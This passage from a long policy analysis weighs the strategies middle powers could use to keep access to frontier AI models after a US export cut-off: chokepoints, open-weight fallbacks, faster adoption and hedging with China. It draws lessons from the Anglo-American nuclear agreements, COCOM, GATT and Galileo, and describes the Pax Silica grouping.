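Access to restricted models requires a different kind of agreement. Less than two weeks before the June order, Anthropic had extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Leicht thinks allies that want such models will have to meet American security standards, including limits on their ties to China.

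The deals governments have signed so far fall well short of this. The United Arab Emirates struggled even to get permission to import the chips for its data centres, so it could not ask for much more. In Norway, OpenAI partly withdrew from its Stargate project and Microsoft took over the construction. Britain's technology agreement with the United States ran into trouble in December 2025, when American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks. OpenAI then backed away from its British data centre plans, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Leicht said in June that none of the existing deals guaranteed access to frontier models. He now recommends making such deals with companies rather than the American government, because the government can use them to demand concessions on unrelated matters.

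Forethought suggests middle powers could also buy shares in frontier AI companies once they are publicly listed. A country that did so would get back some of the profits its businesses were sending abroad. It would probably gain little control, since a small shareholder cannot make a company ignore a government order restricting exports.

### Holding a chokepoint

Some countries without frontier models control chokepoints, which are suppliers or production steps that others cannot replace quickly. If the United States stopped selling AI models or chips to its allies, the Netherlands could block exports of ASML's lithography machines and South Korea could block exports of memory chips. Washington might therefore decide that cutting off its allies was not worth the retaliation.

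The threats would take effect at very different speeds. A company can switch off a model within hours, as Anthropic did. A Dutch embargo would mostly hurt chip production a few years later, because factories that already have ASML's machines could keep using them. It would work sooner if ASML also stopped servicing those machines. A Korean memory embargo would work faster than a ban on new machines because every new AI processor needs memory, although Micron could supply some of it. Data centres that already had their chips would be unaffected. Threatening such embargoes is therefore better at discouraging a long cut-off than at ending a sudden one.

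If the Netherlands and South Korea withheld chipmaking machines and memory chips from the United States, ASML and SK Hynix would lose some of their best customers, and the United States would have a stronger reason to build its own replacements. The Dutch government might also need American consent for ASML to sell its machines elsewhere.

Leicht proposes that the coalition openly use this leverage to protect the joint frontier project, by threatening to withhold materials and equipment if Washington blocked its chip purchases. He expects Nvidia to side with the coalition, since it needs those supplies to stay in business. But the coalition could not easily use the same threat to also demand access to American models, so countries would be betting one of their strongest assets on the project.

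Brookings thinks middle powers should not use these positions to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It would rather they remind the United States that each side needs the other. The two views differ less than they seem to, because mutual dependence restrains Washington only if it thinks its allies might one day stop supplying it. An unspoken threat is less provocative, but American officials may overlook it. Leicht believes they hardly considered allies when they issued the June order.

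Some useful chokepoints lie outside the chip industry. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht advises governments to find a sector that is needed to turn AI progress into real-world results. An AI system might design a cancer drug, for example, but someone still has to run the trials and build the factory. Countries with good hospitals, drug plants or robot makers could become more valuable as AI improves. But they could lose this advantage if American investors bought the companies, or if the United States used AI to build similar factories at home.

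### Keeping an open-weight model in reserve

In a shutdown like the one in June, a government could switch to an open-weight model it had already downloaded. Brookings recommends keeping such models as a fallback, and downloading them costs almost nothing.

The main expense of keeping an open-weight model as a backup is having enough chips and trained staff to run it for everyone who would suddenly need it. If those chips sit idle most of the time, the country spends a great deal to prepare for a rare emergency. Leicht warns that a country that ran its whole economy on equipment meant for a crisis would go broke before the crisis came. A cheaper approach is to use the model every day for routine work, such as translation or summaries, and switch its chips to essential services in an emergency.

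Organisations also need to be able to change models without breaking their other systems. Software built for one company's model may depend on that model's particular tools and behaviour. Leicht therefore recommends that countries build or buy an independent layer of software between their applications and the model they use. A hospital could then replace Claude with a Chinese model in hours or days, though it would need to test the replacement in advance to know whether it was safe.

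This strategy works much better for ordinary tasks, such as drafting letters, than for security, because attackers may have newer models. That weakness will grow if Chinese developers stop publishing their best models.

### Adopting AI faster than the leader

Countries that cannot build the best models might still make better use of them. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank that published the report, notes that middle powers already have working economies and public services to transform, which the least developed countries often lack.

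WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) makes a similar case for Britain and Canada. It accepts that some military uses may need the best model, but argues that models near the frontier are good enough for most work in manufacturing, health care and shipping. The high rates of AI use in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates give this some support, though high use doesn't guarantee faster growth.

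Adoption needs less public money than a frontier project, but it takes a lot of political effort. Governments have to change how offices work, let companies reorganise jobs and decide who may see sensitive data. Leicht and Ball call it "a generational effort", which is a problem if AI is changing as fast as some forecasters think.

Forethought argues that heavy use also gives a country some protection, since AI companies would lose more money by cutting it off. But this protection is weakest when the country is getting a good bargain. The German machine maker, for example, saves €10 million a year with a model that costs €1 million to run. If competition keeps the price near €1 million, the AI company makes almost no profit from this customer and would lose little by dropping it, while the machine maker would lose €9 million a year. If the AI company has no competitors and charges nearly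 €10 million, it would lose nearly €9 million a year by dropping the machine maker, but the machine maker is hardly better off for using the model.

Officials who order a cut-off for security reasons may not care much about the company's losses. Wider adoption would therefore make a country richer while access lasts but increase the damage if access ends. A country that relies on this strategy needs a fallback more than a country that has barely started using AI.

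### Keeping China as an alternative supplier

A country that can buy from China has another supplier if it is cut off from American models, so it can bargain better with American companies. Leicht wants middle powers to choose the United States as their main partner, but he accepts that some will do well by playing the two suppliers off against each other.

According to Chatham House, a country that aligns with one superpower gets advanced technology quickly and doesn't have to pay for its own or manage several suppliers. This may be the most sensible choice for a state with an urgent security threat or little technical capacity. But the country has fewer options if the superpower's priorities change, and it may have to adopt rules and standards that conflict with its own.

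A country that deals with both the United States and China can lose access to the better models. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Tom Reed, mentioned a *Wired* report that Anthropic's decision to give the Korean company SK Telecom access to Mythos was one reason for the June order, because the administration alleged that SK Telecom had ties to China. If the report is right, those alleged ties contributed to a shutdown that affected everyone. American officials are also considering whether to let partners in Washington's Pax Silica supply-chain group join Chinese-led groups.

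A country that uses downloaded Chinese weights has fewer ties to China for American officials to object to than one that relies on a service in China. A country that let Huawei build its data centres would find it harder to switch back, and might lose its chance of getting restricted American models.

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* suggests that whether countries can stay neutral depends partly on how the United States and China see their competition. If the two superpowers think AI will give them a decisive military advantage, they will guard their best systems from third countries that might pass them to the other side. If they mainly compete for customers, they have more reason to tolerate a buyer that uses systems from both.

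### Which strategy suits which future

All these strategies depend on forecasts about AI. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article from October, Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil (2026) sort possible futures by how fast the best models improve and by the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open-weight or other cheap alternatives. Of the four resulting worlds, Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium, and the names of the other three suggest the following layout.

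| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |

In a scenario called Chokepoint World, one company or a few have advanced AI that others cannot copy. They have learned to prevent distillation and keep their methods secret, and American export controls keep China short of chips. National security agencies then push to restrict the strongest models, and most of the public never gets to use them. Winter-Levy and colleagues think the best option for some middle powers is to control something the frontier companies need, or to create another form of dependence that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off.

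If the premium on frontier models is large but progress is slow, countries have more time to negotiate. A compute-for-access deal takes a year or two to produce a data centre, which is acceptable if the models it guarantees access to are still among the best when the centre opens. A joint frontier project is also more plausible than it would be if progress were fast, because the frontier would advance less while the coalition was building.

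If the best models are worth only slightly more than the good ones nearly everyone can get cheaply, adoption is the obvious priority. If AI progresses quickly, companies and governments that are slow to reorganise could fall behind within a few years, even with the same AI as their competitors. If progress is slow, slow adopters can learn from others' mistakes, and a country that has spent hundreds of billions on its own model will probably regret it.

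Winter-Levy and colleagues conclude that chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI is most dangerous to middle powers. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open, gather information and insure themselves against the worst outcomes. They cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's investment in electric-vehicle infrastructure in the 2010s as bets that succeeded.

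Taiwan, however, needed decades to become indispensable, and in Chokepoint World a country may have only a few years. The strategy is therefore best for countries that already have an industry the United States needs, such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. They can protect that industry from foreign takeovers and invest in the next generation of equipment. Most other countries have no such industry and would do better to offer electricity and sites for data centres, or to join a group that includes a country with a chokepoint.

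The frontier premium can also differ between tasks. It is small for much office work but large for hacking. A government could therefore buy cheap, replaceable models for most of its work and save its bargaining power for the few uses where a weaker model would leave it vulnerable.

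## How older agreements handled technology gaps

Weaker countries have bargained over a stronger state's technology before, in nuclear energy, computers and satellite navigation. Britain's first nuclear agreement with the United States collapsed after three years, but its second, signed in 1958, is still in force.

### Britain, the United States and the bomb

In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research. A committee of British scientists had set out the steps for building a uranium bomb, while American research lacked urgency. President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British showed no enthusiasm, according to the historian Andrew Brown in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned that however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely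 at his mercy". A year later the Americans had the Manhattan Project, and Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. The minister in charge called British research "a dwindling asset". By then the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists join.

Roosevelt and Churchill ended the standoff with the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Britain joined the American project, and each country promised not to use the bomb against a third country, or tell a third country about it, without the other's consent. In return, Churchill gave up any claim to post-war commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian allocated materials and settled disputes. Scientists working on the same part of the project could exchange everything they knew. Knowledge about designing and running large plants, which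 Britain would need after the war, could be shared only if it would help finish the bomb quickly.

In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code name for the atomic bomb project, the two leaders agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt told nobody in his government about it and died seven months later. In November 1945 President Truman signed a second promise, of "full and effective cooperation". When Britain asked for help with a plutonium reactor, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him it meant anything more, according to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* by Arneson, a State Department official.

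Congress then settled the question with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. The act made sharing restricted nuclear information a crime that could carry the death penalty. An early draft had allowed some scientific exchange, but news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened its opponents in Congress.

Britain still had some leverage. It was getting half of the newly available uranium ore, far more than it needed, while the American programme was running short. On paper it also had a veto over American use of the bomb. In January 1948 a new understanding replaced the Quebec Agreement, and Britain gave up the veto and most of the ore in exchange for information in nine agreed areas. Arneson conceded that the Americans shared less in those areas than Britain wanted. When Britain asked for complete collaboration after the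 Soviet Union's first nuclear test in 1949, it had little left to trade. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme, then confessed that he had passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, and the talks stopped.

A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin argued that Britain could not "acquiesce in an American monopoly". Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, and a month later the United States exploded a far more powerful thermonuclear device. Britain tested its own hydrogen bomb in 1957.

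In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which made American leaders feel vulnerable. British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan took the opportunity to propose that Britain and the United States pool their efforts. In 1958 Congress changed the law to let the president share nuclear weapon designs, but only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" on its own weapons, and only Britain qualified. The two countries signed the Mutual Defense Agreement on July 3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement*.

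Britain's bomb was therefore a legal condition of the agreement, but not its only cause. Brown gives much of the credit to Sputnik and to the trust between Macmillan and President Eisenhower. *Military nuclear relations between the United States and Great Britain* (Ball, 2009) argues that the politics can't be understood without the ties between the armed forces, especially the two air forces. The American air force had decided to share some of its targeting plans in 1956, once British bombers were carrying nuclear weapons.

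Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium in return for highly enriched uranium and tritium, another bomb material. The UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* credits the agreement with greatly reducing the cost of Britain's deterrent. Parts of the agreement used to expire unless the two governments renewed them, which they had recently done every ten years. IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) reports that a July 2024 amendment removed the end date for transfers of nuclear materials and equipment.

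### The Baruch Plan

While Congress was closing off exchange with Britain, the American government offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. The offer began as a State Department study, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed an international authority that would run uranium mines, enrichment plants and other dangerous activities itself. The authority would do research as well as inspections because, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, inspectors who did not understand the latest technology might fail to recognise a new threat.

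Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had appointed as negotiator, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. Violators would face automatic punishment, and the Soviet Union could not use its Security Council veto to escape it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would guarantee to eliminate its own bombs once the authority could ensure that no other state could build one. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a proposal to ban nuclear weapons first.

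Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and stop its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. If the United States later changed its mind about giving them up, the Soviet Union would have no bomb and no programme. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The United States did little to make its promise to give up its bombs more believable, and it tested two in the Pacific that July.

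The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years 1944 to 1951, finds that radical plans for international control can win broad support, and the commission's vote is evidence for this.

A different order of steps might not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's papers which show that he became more willing to accept inspections. One of the delegation's scientists had complained that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any checking, and in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he never stopped it. Gromyko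 said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from Fuchs's information, and the commission closed in 1952.

### Reactors in exchange for promises

By 1953 the United States had already lost its nuclear monopoly. In December of that year, Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which countries would get reactors, fuel and training if they used them only for peaceful purposes and allowed inspections. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and a co-author point out that the offer also served the Cold War aim of keeping the United States in the technological lead. The proposal led to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. *Can a dual mandate be a model* (Law and Ho, 2023) describes the agency's two tasks as promoting nuclear technology and controlling it.

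A government declares to the agency how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it is kept. The agency's inspectors compare the declaration with plant records, take samples, and install seals and cameras. These checks are feasible because a bomb needs kilograms of particular materials that are difficult to make.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, turned the offer into a worldwide bargain. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members accept IAEA inspections and promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

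President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty helped limit the spread, as did American security guarantees to countries such as Japan and West Germany, which could have built a bomb. Some members of the treaty cheated. Iraq ran a secret programme that inspectors missed until after the 1991 Gulf War because they had mostly visited the sites Iraq declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

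The five nuclear powers have kept much less of their side of the treaty. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly through American and Russian cuts, but none of the five has disarmed. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament, and no inspector checks their progress.

India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1950s Canada gave it a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, and India promised to use them peacefully. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor, which no inspectors had been watching. India said the explosion was peaceful and so did not break its promise. Canada disagreed and ended its nuclear cooperation.

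The main suppliers, including the Soviet Union, responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreeing on common export rules. Congress passed a stricter law in 1978. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists the conditions that American agreements must now normally include. The buyer may not use American supplies for any nuclear explosive, even one it describes as peaceful, as India did. It needs American consent before it passes the supplies on or extracts plutonium from the fuel. If it explodes a device, the United States may demand everything back, though a reactor that had been running for years would be hard to return.

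The 1978 law also affected earlier agreements. In 1963 the United States had agreed to fuel two American-built power reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, for 30 years. The law required India to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, which the 1963 agreement had not. India refused, American deliveries stopped, and France took over the supply in 1982. The United States considered the new requirement a reasonable response to the 1974 test, but India thought its supplier had changed the contract halfway through.

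India eventually became too important to exclude from nuclear trade. The US Congress exempted it from some of the requirements in 2006, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did the same in 2008, although India kept its nuclear weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### COCOM's vetoes and leaks

The nuclear suppliers' rules resembled those of an older group, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which the United States and its allies ran in Paris from January 1950 to keep militarily useful technology from communist countries. COCOM had no treaty and could not punish anyone. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, gives the most detailed account of how COCOM worked and doubts that its founders ever wrote their understanding down.

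Members kept separate lists of weapons, nuclear items, and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. They argued mostly about the industrial goods. They needed the committee's permission to sell the most sensitive of these, but could sell others in limited quantities or if they monitored how the buyer used them.

A West German company that wanted to sell a restricted computer to Hungary would ask its government, which would ask the committee for an exception. The decision had to be unanimous, so any member could block the sale, but the committee rejected only 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. These figures may understate the committee's effect, since companies had little reason to request exceptions they expected it to deny. The United States also made about half of all requests, probably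 because its companies led in computers.

Members were supposed to decide within 18 days, with a two-week extension if necessary, but American reviews often took longer. Some Europeans suspected Washington of holding up their sales to help American companies. They also resented needing an American licence to resell certain American goods. A French official complained that countries blocked the sale of products they could not yet make themselves and changed their minds once they could.

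At first the allies cooperated because they needed American money. In 1949 Western Europe got $6.3 billion in American aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe came to $1.8 billion. A 1951 law threatened to end aid to countries that sold restricted goods, though no president carried out the threat. By 1955 trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid. The allies stayed in the committee but pressed for a shorter list of restricted goods, which fell from 285 items in 1952 to 149 in 1976. They also found the committee useful for their own purposes. Japan, for example, could point to the list to refuse a Chinese or Soviet request without giving offence.

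The committee's controls had several weaknesses. Neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland made some of the goods it restricted and cooperated only informally. Member governments sometimes bypassed the committee. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes an American company, Cyril Bath, that applied in 1976 to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The American government agreed because France was already selling similar machines there. The committee refused because France would not admit to the sales. The Soviet Union got the French machines, and Cyril Bath lost the order.

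The best-known leak began in 1981. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. The Soviet Union had learned from an American spy ring that the US Navy could track its submarines by their propeller noise. Toshiba Machine got its export licence by describing the machines as a simpler model. The damage is hard to measure because Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived. According to Wrubel, the United States had overlooked its allies' violations until this case because it feared that complaints would break up COCOM.

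COCOM probably delayed the Soviet Union more than it stopped it. Soviet engineers copied IBM's System/360 computers, but their first versions appeared in the early 1970s, several years after IBM began delivering the originals in 1965. According to the National Academies, the controls were tightest after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when the United States persuaded its partners to allow no exceptions.

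COCOM lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc collapsed, and its 17 members closed it on March 31, 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, reports that it began in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. Members agree on lists of weapons and sensitive goods and tell one another about some of their exports and refusals, but each government decides which exports to allow, and other members cannot veto them. Changes to the lists require every member's agreement, so Russia can block them. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and several allies have introduced some matching controls outside the Arrangement.

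### The "technology gap" of the 1960s

Export controls could also alienate allies. In the mid-1960s Washington refused to license powerful computers for France's nuclear weapons programme. France responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, which created a national computer company. Gilpin (1968) writes in *European disunion and the technology gap* that President de Gaulle had already warned his government that Western Europe risked "economic and political subjugation" by the United States.

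In 1967 the French publisher Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber wrote a bestseller about this fear, *The American Challenge*. He wrote that in 15 years American industry in Europe might be the world's third industrial power, after the United States and the Soviet Union.

By then Italy had proposed a remedy. In September 1966 its foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, gave the Americans a plan for a ten-year programme in fields such as computers, aircraft, satellites and atomic energy. An international institution would coordinate the European work and carry out a technology agreement with the United States. The idea had come up in June, when Secretary of State Dean Rusk mentioned a "Marshall Plan for Technology" to Fanfani. The State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, a collection of documents from the time, includes a telegram that Rusk received the next day from his deputy, George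 Ball. Ball thought Europe's companies were too small and spent too little on research, and that a subsidy might preserve these bad habits. He added that American exports depended on better technology and that "we should not give it away for nothing".

Italian officials admitted that their main purpose was political. They wanted to revive NATO and perhaps win back France, which was leaving the alliance's military command. *Alla ricerca della modernità* (2017) finds a similar motive in Britain's rival plan for a European technological community. Britain wanted to join the Common Market and hoped its science would help.

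President Johnson publicly welcomed the Italian initiative and appointed a committee under his science adviser, Donald Hornig. In January 1967 the committee concluded that the gap was "mainly a political problem although it has roots in actual disparities". It recommended turning European resentment into support for European integration. Hornig had also suggested an advanced NATO computer centre that European governments and companies could use, and NATO was still discussing it in October 1968.

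The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, examined nine industries. It shifted its attention from who owned the technology to how companies used it, which its 1971 study, *The conditions for success in technological innovation*, also covered. These studies helped calm the dispute. After Hornig's committee reported, American diplomats wrote in the State Department's *Airgram From the Mission to the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development* that the subject no longer aroused strong emotions. They advised against publishing the committee's report in case it revived the argument.

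Servan-Schreiber's forecast looked wrong fairly soon. The Spectator's *Catching up* argued in 1975 that Western Europe had been steadily catching up since the war. Two years later, Time's *Europe's new worry is that U.S. firms are cutting back* reported the opposite of what he had feared. French workers produced roughly three-quarters as much per hour as Americans in the early 1970s, and about as much by the early 1990s. Nelson (1967), in *The Technology Gap*, had argued for calm because the gap had existed since the nineteenth century and Europe had grown rich anyway.

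But he was largely right about computers. A joint venture between French, German and Dutch computer makers collapsed in 1975, and Europe never produced a lasting rival to IBM or later to Microsoft. More than 30 years after the book was published, Time described American corporate dominance as an accepted reality. Europe did succeed in aircraft, because governments backed Airbus patiently, and it eventually delivered more planes than Boeing. Europe could therefore become nearly as productive as the United States while still depending on it for a central technology.

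### Equal treatment in trade

Most European companies got American technology by buying it, and trade rules made this easier. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 countries signed in 1947, includes a "most-favoured-nation" rule. If a member lowers its tariff on French computers, it must charge every other member the same tariff on theirs. The rule also applies to exports, so a small country gets the same terms that a large one negotiated.

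GATT has a large exception for national security. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export licensing discriminated against it, and the other members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to one. GATT was therefore compatible with COCOM's export controls, and it did little to help a country that a technology leader chose to cut off.

The Information Technology Agreement of December 1996 went further for one industry by committing participants to abolish tariffs on computers, chips, telecommunications equipment and similar goods, most of them by 2000. Under the equal-treatment rule, countries that had not signed would benefit too, so every country had a reason to wait for others to sign first. To prevent this, the signatories made the agreement take effect only once it covered about 90% of world trade in these products. It reached that threshold in 1997 and now covers about 97%.

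Governments could enforce the agreement through the World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over from GATT in 1995. When the European Union charged duties on some flat screens and printers, the United States, Japan and Taiwan complained, and won in 2010. But the WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A country that loses a case can now stall the ruling by appealing, since the body can't hear the appeal. India did this in 2023 after a ruling against its tariffs on phones and other electronics.

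The agreement lowered the price of technology but did not require anyone to share it. A country could import chips duty-free without knowing how to make them or being allowed to buy the best ones.

### GPS and Galileo

The United States built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its armed forces. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan offered the signal to civilians everywhere. They can use it without paying or signing an agreement. Receivers only pick up the satellites' signals, so another billion users would cost the American government almost nothing.

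At first, the US military deliberately limited the accuracy of the civilian GPS signal to about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this in May 2000, and accuracy immediately improved about tenfold. But the US military still controlled the system and could degrade or jam the signal in a war zone.

European governments decided in 2002 to build their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, although the American one, GPS, was free. Their reasons included jobs and better accuracy, and the French president, Jacques Chirac, had warned that Europe would otherwise become a vassal. The Pentagon objected, partly because it feared that an enemy could use Galileo and that the United States could not jam it without also jamming its own military signal. In 2004 the two sides agreed to separate their military signals and make their civilian ones compatible.

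The planners of Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, had hoped to start service in 2008. Private investors pulled out, taxpayers paid, and the first services began in December 2016 after roughly €10 billion of spending. Europeans still use GPS, because most phones combine signals from both systems, and many users didn't notice when Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019.

Britain had helped to build Galileo but lost its place in the encrypted service for governments when it left the EU. It considered building its own system, at an estimated cost of £3–5 billion, but dropped the plan in 2020. It still has access to the American military GPS signal.

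### Why some arrangements lasted

The arrangements that lasted either gave the leading country something in return or placed little burden on it. The Mutual Defense Agreement brought the United States plutonium and a nuclear-armed ally. Foreign users add nothing to the cost of GPS, and withdrawing it would disrupt airlines and phone networks in allied countries. The Quebec Agreement did neither after 1945, since Britain mostly wanted information and could offer too little in return.

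A promise was also safer if the legislature had accepted it. Roosevelt's wartime promises were secret, and Congress passed the McMahon Act without taking account of them. Congress changed the law to allow the 1958 agreement. Even so, a later law can override an earlier commitment, as happened with India's Tarapur plant.

Verification worked best for things inspectors could measure. The IAEA can weigh plutonium, and its worst failures involved sites it did not visit. COCOM's members relied on what exporters declared on forms, and a milling machine looks much the same whether it will make propellers for tankers or submarines. Any verification scheme for AI would have to find something inspectors could measure.

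The failures had different causes. The United States stopped sharing with Britain in 1946 and stopped supplying Tarapur after 1978. Iraq, North Korea and Toshiba Machine cheated, as did India by Canada's reading of its promise. Technology also spread despite secrecy, as with the Soviet and British bombs, although spies sped up the Soviet one. Some of these causes contributed to others. Soviet spying made Congress less willing to share with Britain, and the McMahon Act gave Britain another reason to build its own bomb.

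Britain, France and the Soviet Union were large enough to build the technologies that the United States would not share, though at great cost and usually several years later. Smaller countries rarely had that choice. They gained most from rules that applied to everyone, such as GATT's, but those rules did not cover the technologies that the leading states considered vital to their security.

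## The American-led and Chinese-led AI groupings

The United States and China have each set up their own arrangements for other countries to join, instead of accepting general rules on who may use frontier AI. None of these arrangements guarantees members continued use of frontier models, though members may get other benefits.

| Arrangement | Began | Participants | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Exports Program | July 2025 | American companies and foreign buyers | US government programme |
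| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | About 25 governments | Non-binding declaration |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 governments | Joint statement of intentions |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | 38 founding members by November | Treaty, not yet fully in operation |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 governments | Declaration |

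### Buying a complete American system

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Under the program, groups of companies put together packages for foreign buyers. Each package includes chips and data centre equipment, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for areas such as health care or farming. The Commerce Department chooses which packages get priority for federal support, such as loans, guarantees and diplomatic help.

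A buyer gets a commercial contract, and every package must comply with American export controls, so an order like the one in June 2026 would still apply to the models in it. But the buyer would keep any chips installed in its own country and could run an open-weight model on them. This makes a package safer than a subscription to a service hosted in the United States.

At a summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, rejected global governance of AI in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). If sovereign AI means AI that a state can run without another state's permission, the state must hold the model's weights. American companies do not hand over the weights of their best models, so a buyer that wanted this kind of sovereignty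 would have to accept a weaker model.

Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, defines sovereignty differently. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he measures it by a country's ability "to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs" and discourages governments from trying to own every layer of the technology. But contributing to a breakthrough does not guarantee being able to use it. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom had presumably helped build the models.

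### What Pax Silica's members sign

Helberg also runs Pax Silica, the main American-led grouping. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States founded it on December 12, 2025, by signing a declaration on the supply chains that AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models.

*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, has only one sentence on access to the technology as a whole, in which the signatories say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack". They promise only to try, and they do not define a trusted partner. The declaration has no notice period for withdrawing access and no procedure for complaints.

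Members' obligations are almost as vague. Members intend to cooperate on screening foreign investment, responding to unfair trade practices and enforcing their own rules to protect sensitive technology. Unlike COCOM, Pax Silica has no committee in which members vote on one another's exports.

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came six months after Pax Silica was founded and made no exception for its members. The earlier Diffusion Framework had given Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia a published first-tier status. Pax Silica includes countries that the Framework had put in its second tier, such as Israel, Singapore and India, but it gives none of its members such a definite status.

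Counts of Pax Silica's members vary. Brookings counted 24 signatories in September 2026, including the EU, which joined in late June after France initially opposed it. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), from the American technology policy institute ITIF, counted 25 in August. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean notes that critics call the group unfocused and centred on the United States, and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

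Members of Pax Silica disagree about what kind of group it is. When India was deciding what to expect from it, much of the Indian press described it as a semiconductor group, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and some commentators called it a club whose members could enforce chokepoints against outsiders. The State Department has consistently described it as mainly about AI.

### What members receive

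Helberg calls Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). Its most concrete projects concern minerals, factories and shipping. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund and hoped to attract private and sovereign wealth funds. Even if Congress provides the full amount, it is less than 0.05% of what the five largest American technology companies were expected to invest in 2026.

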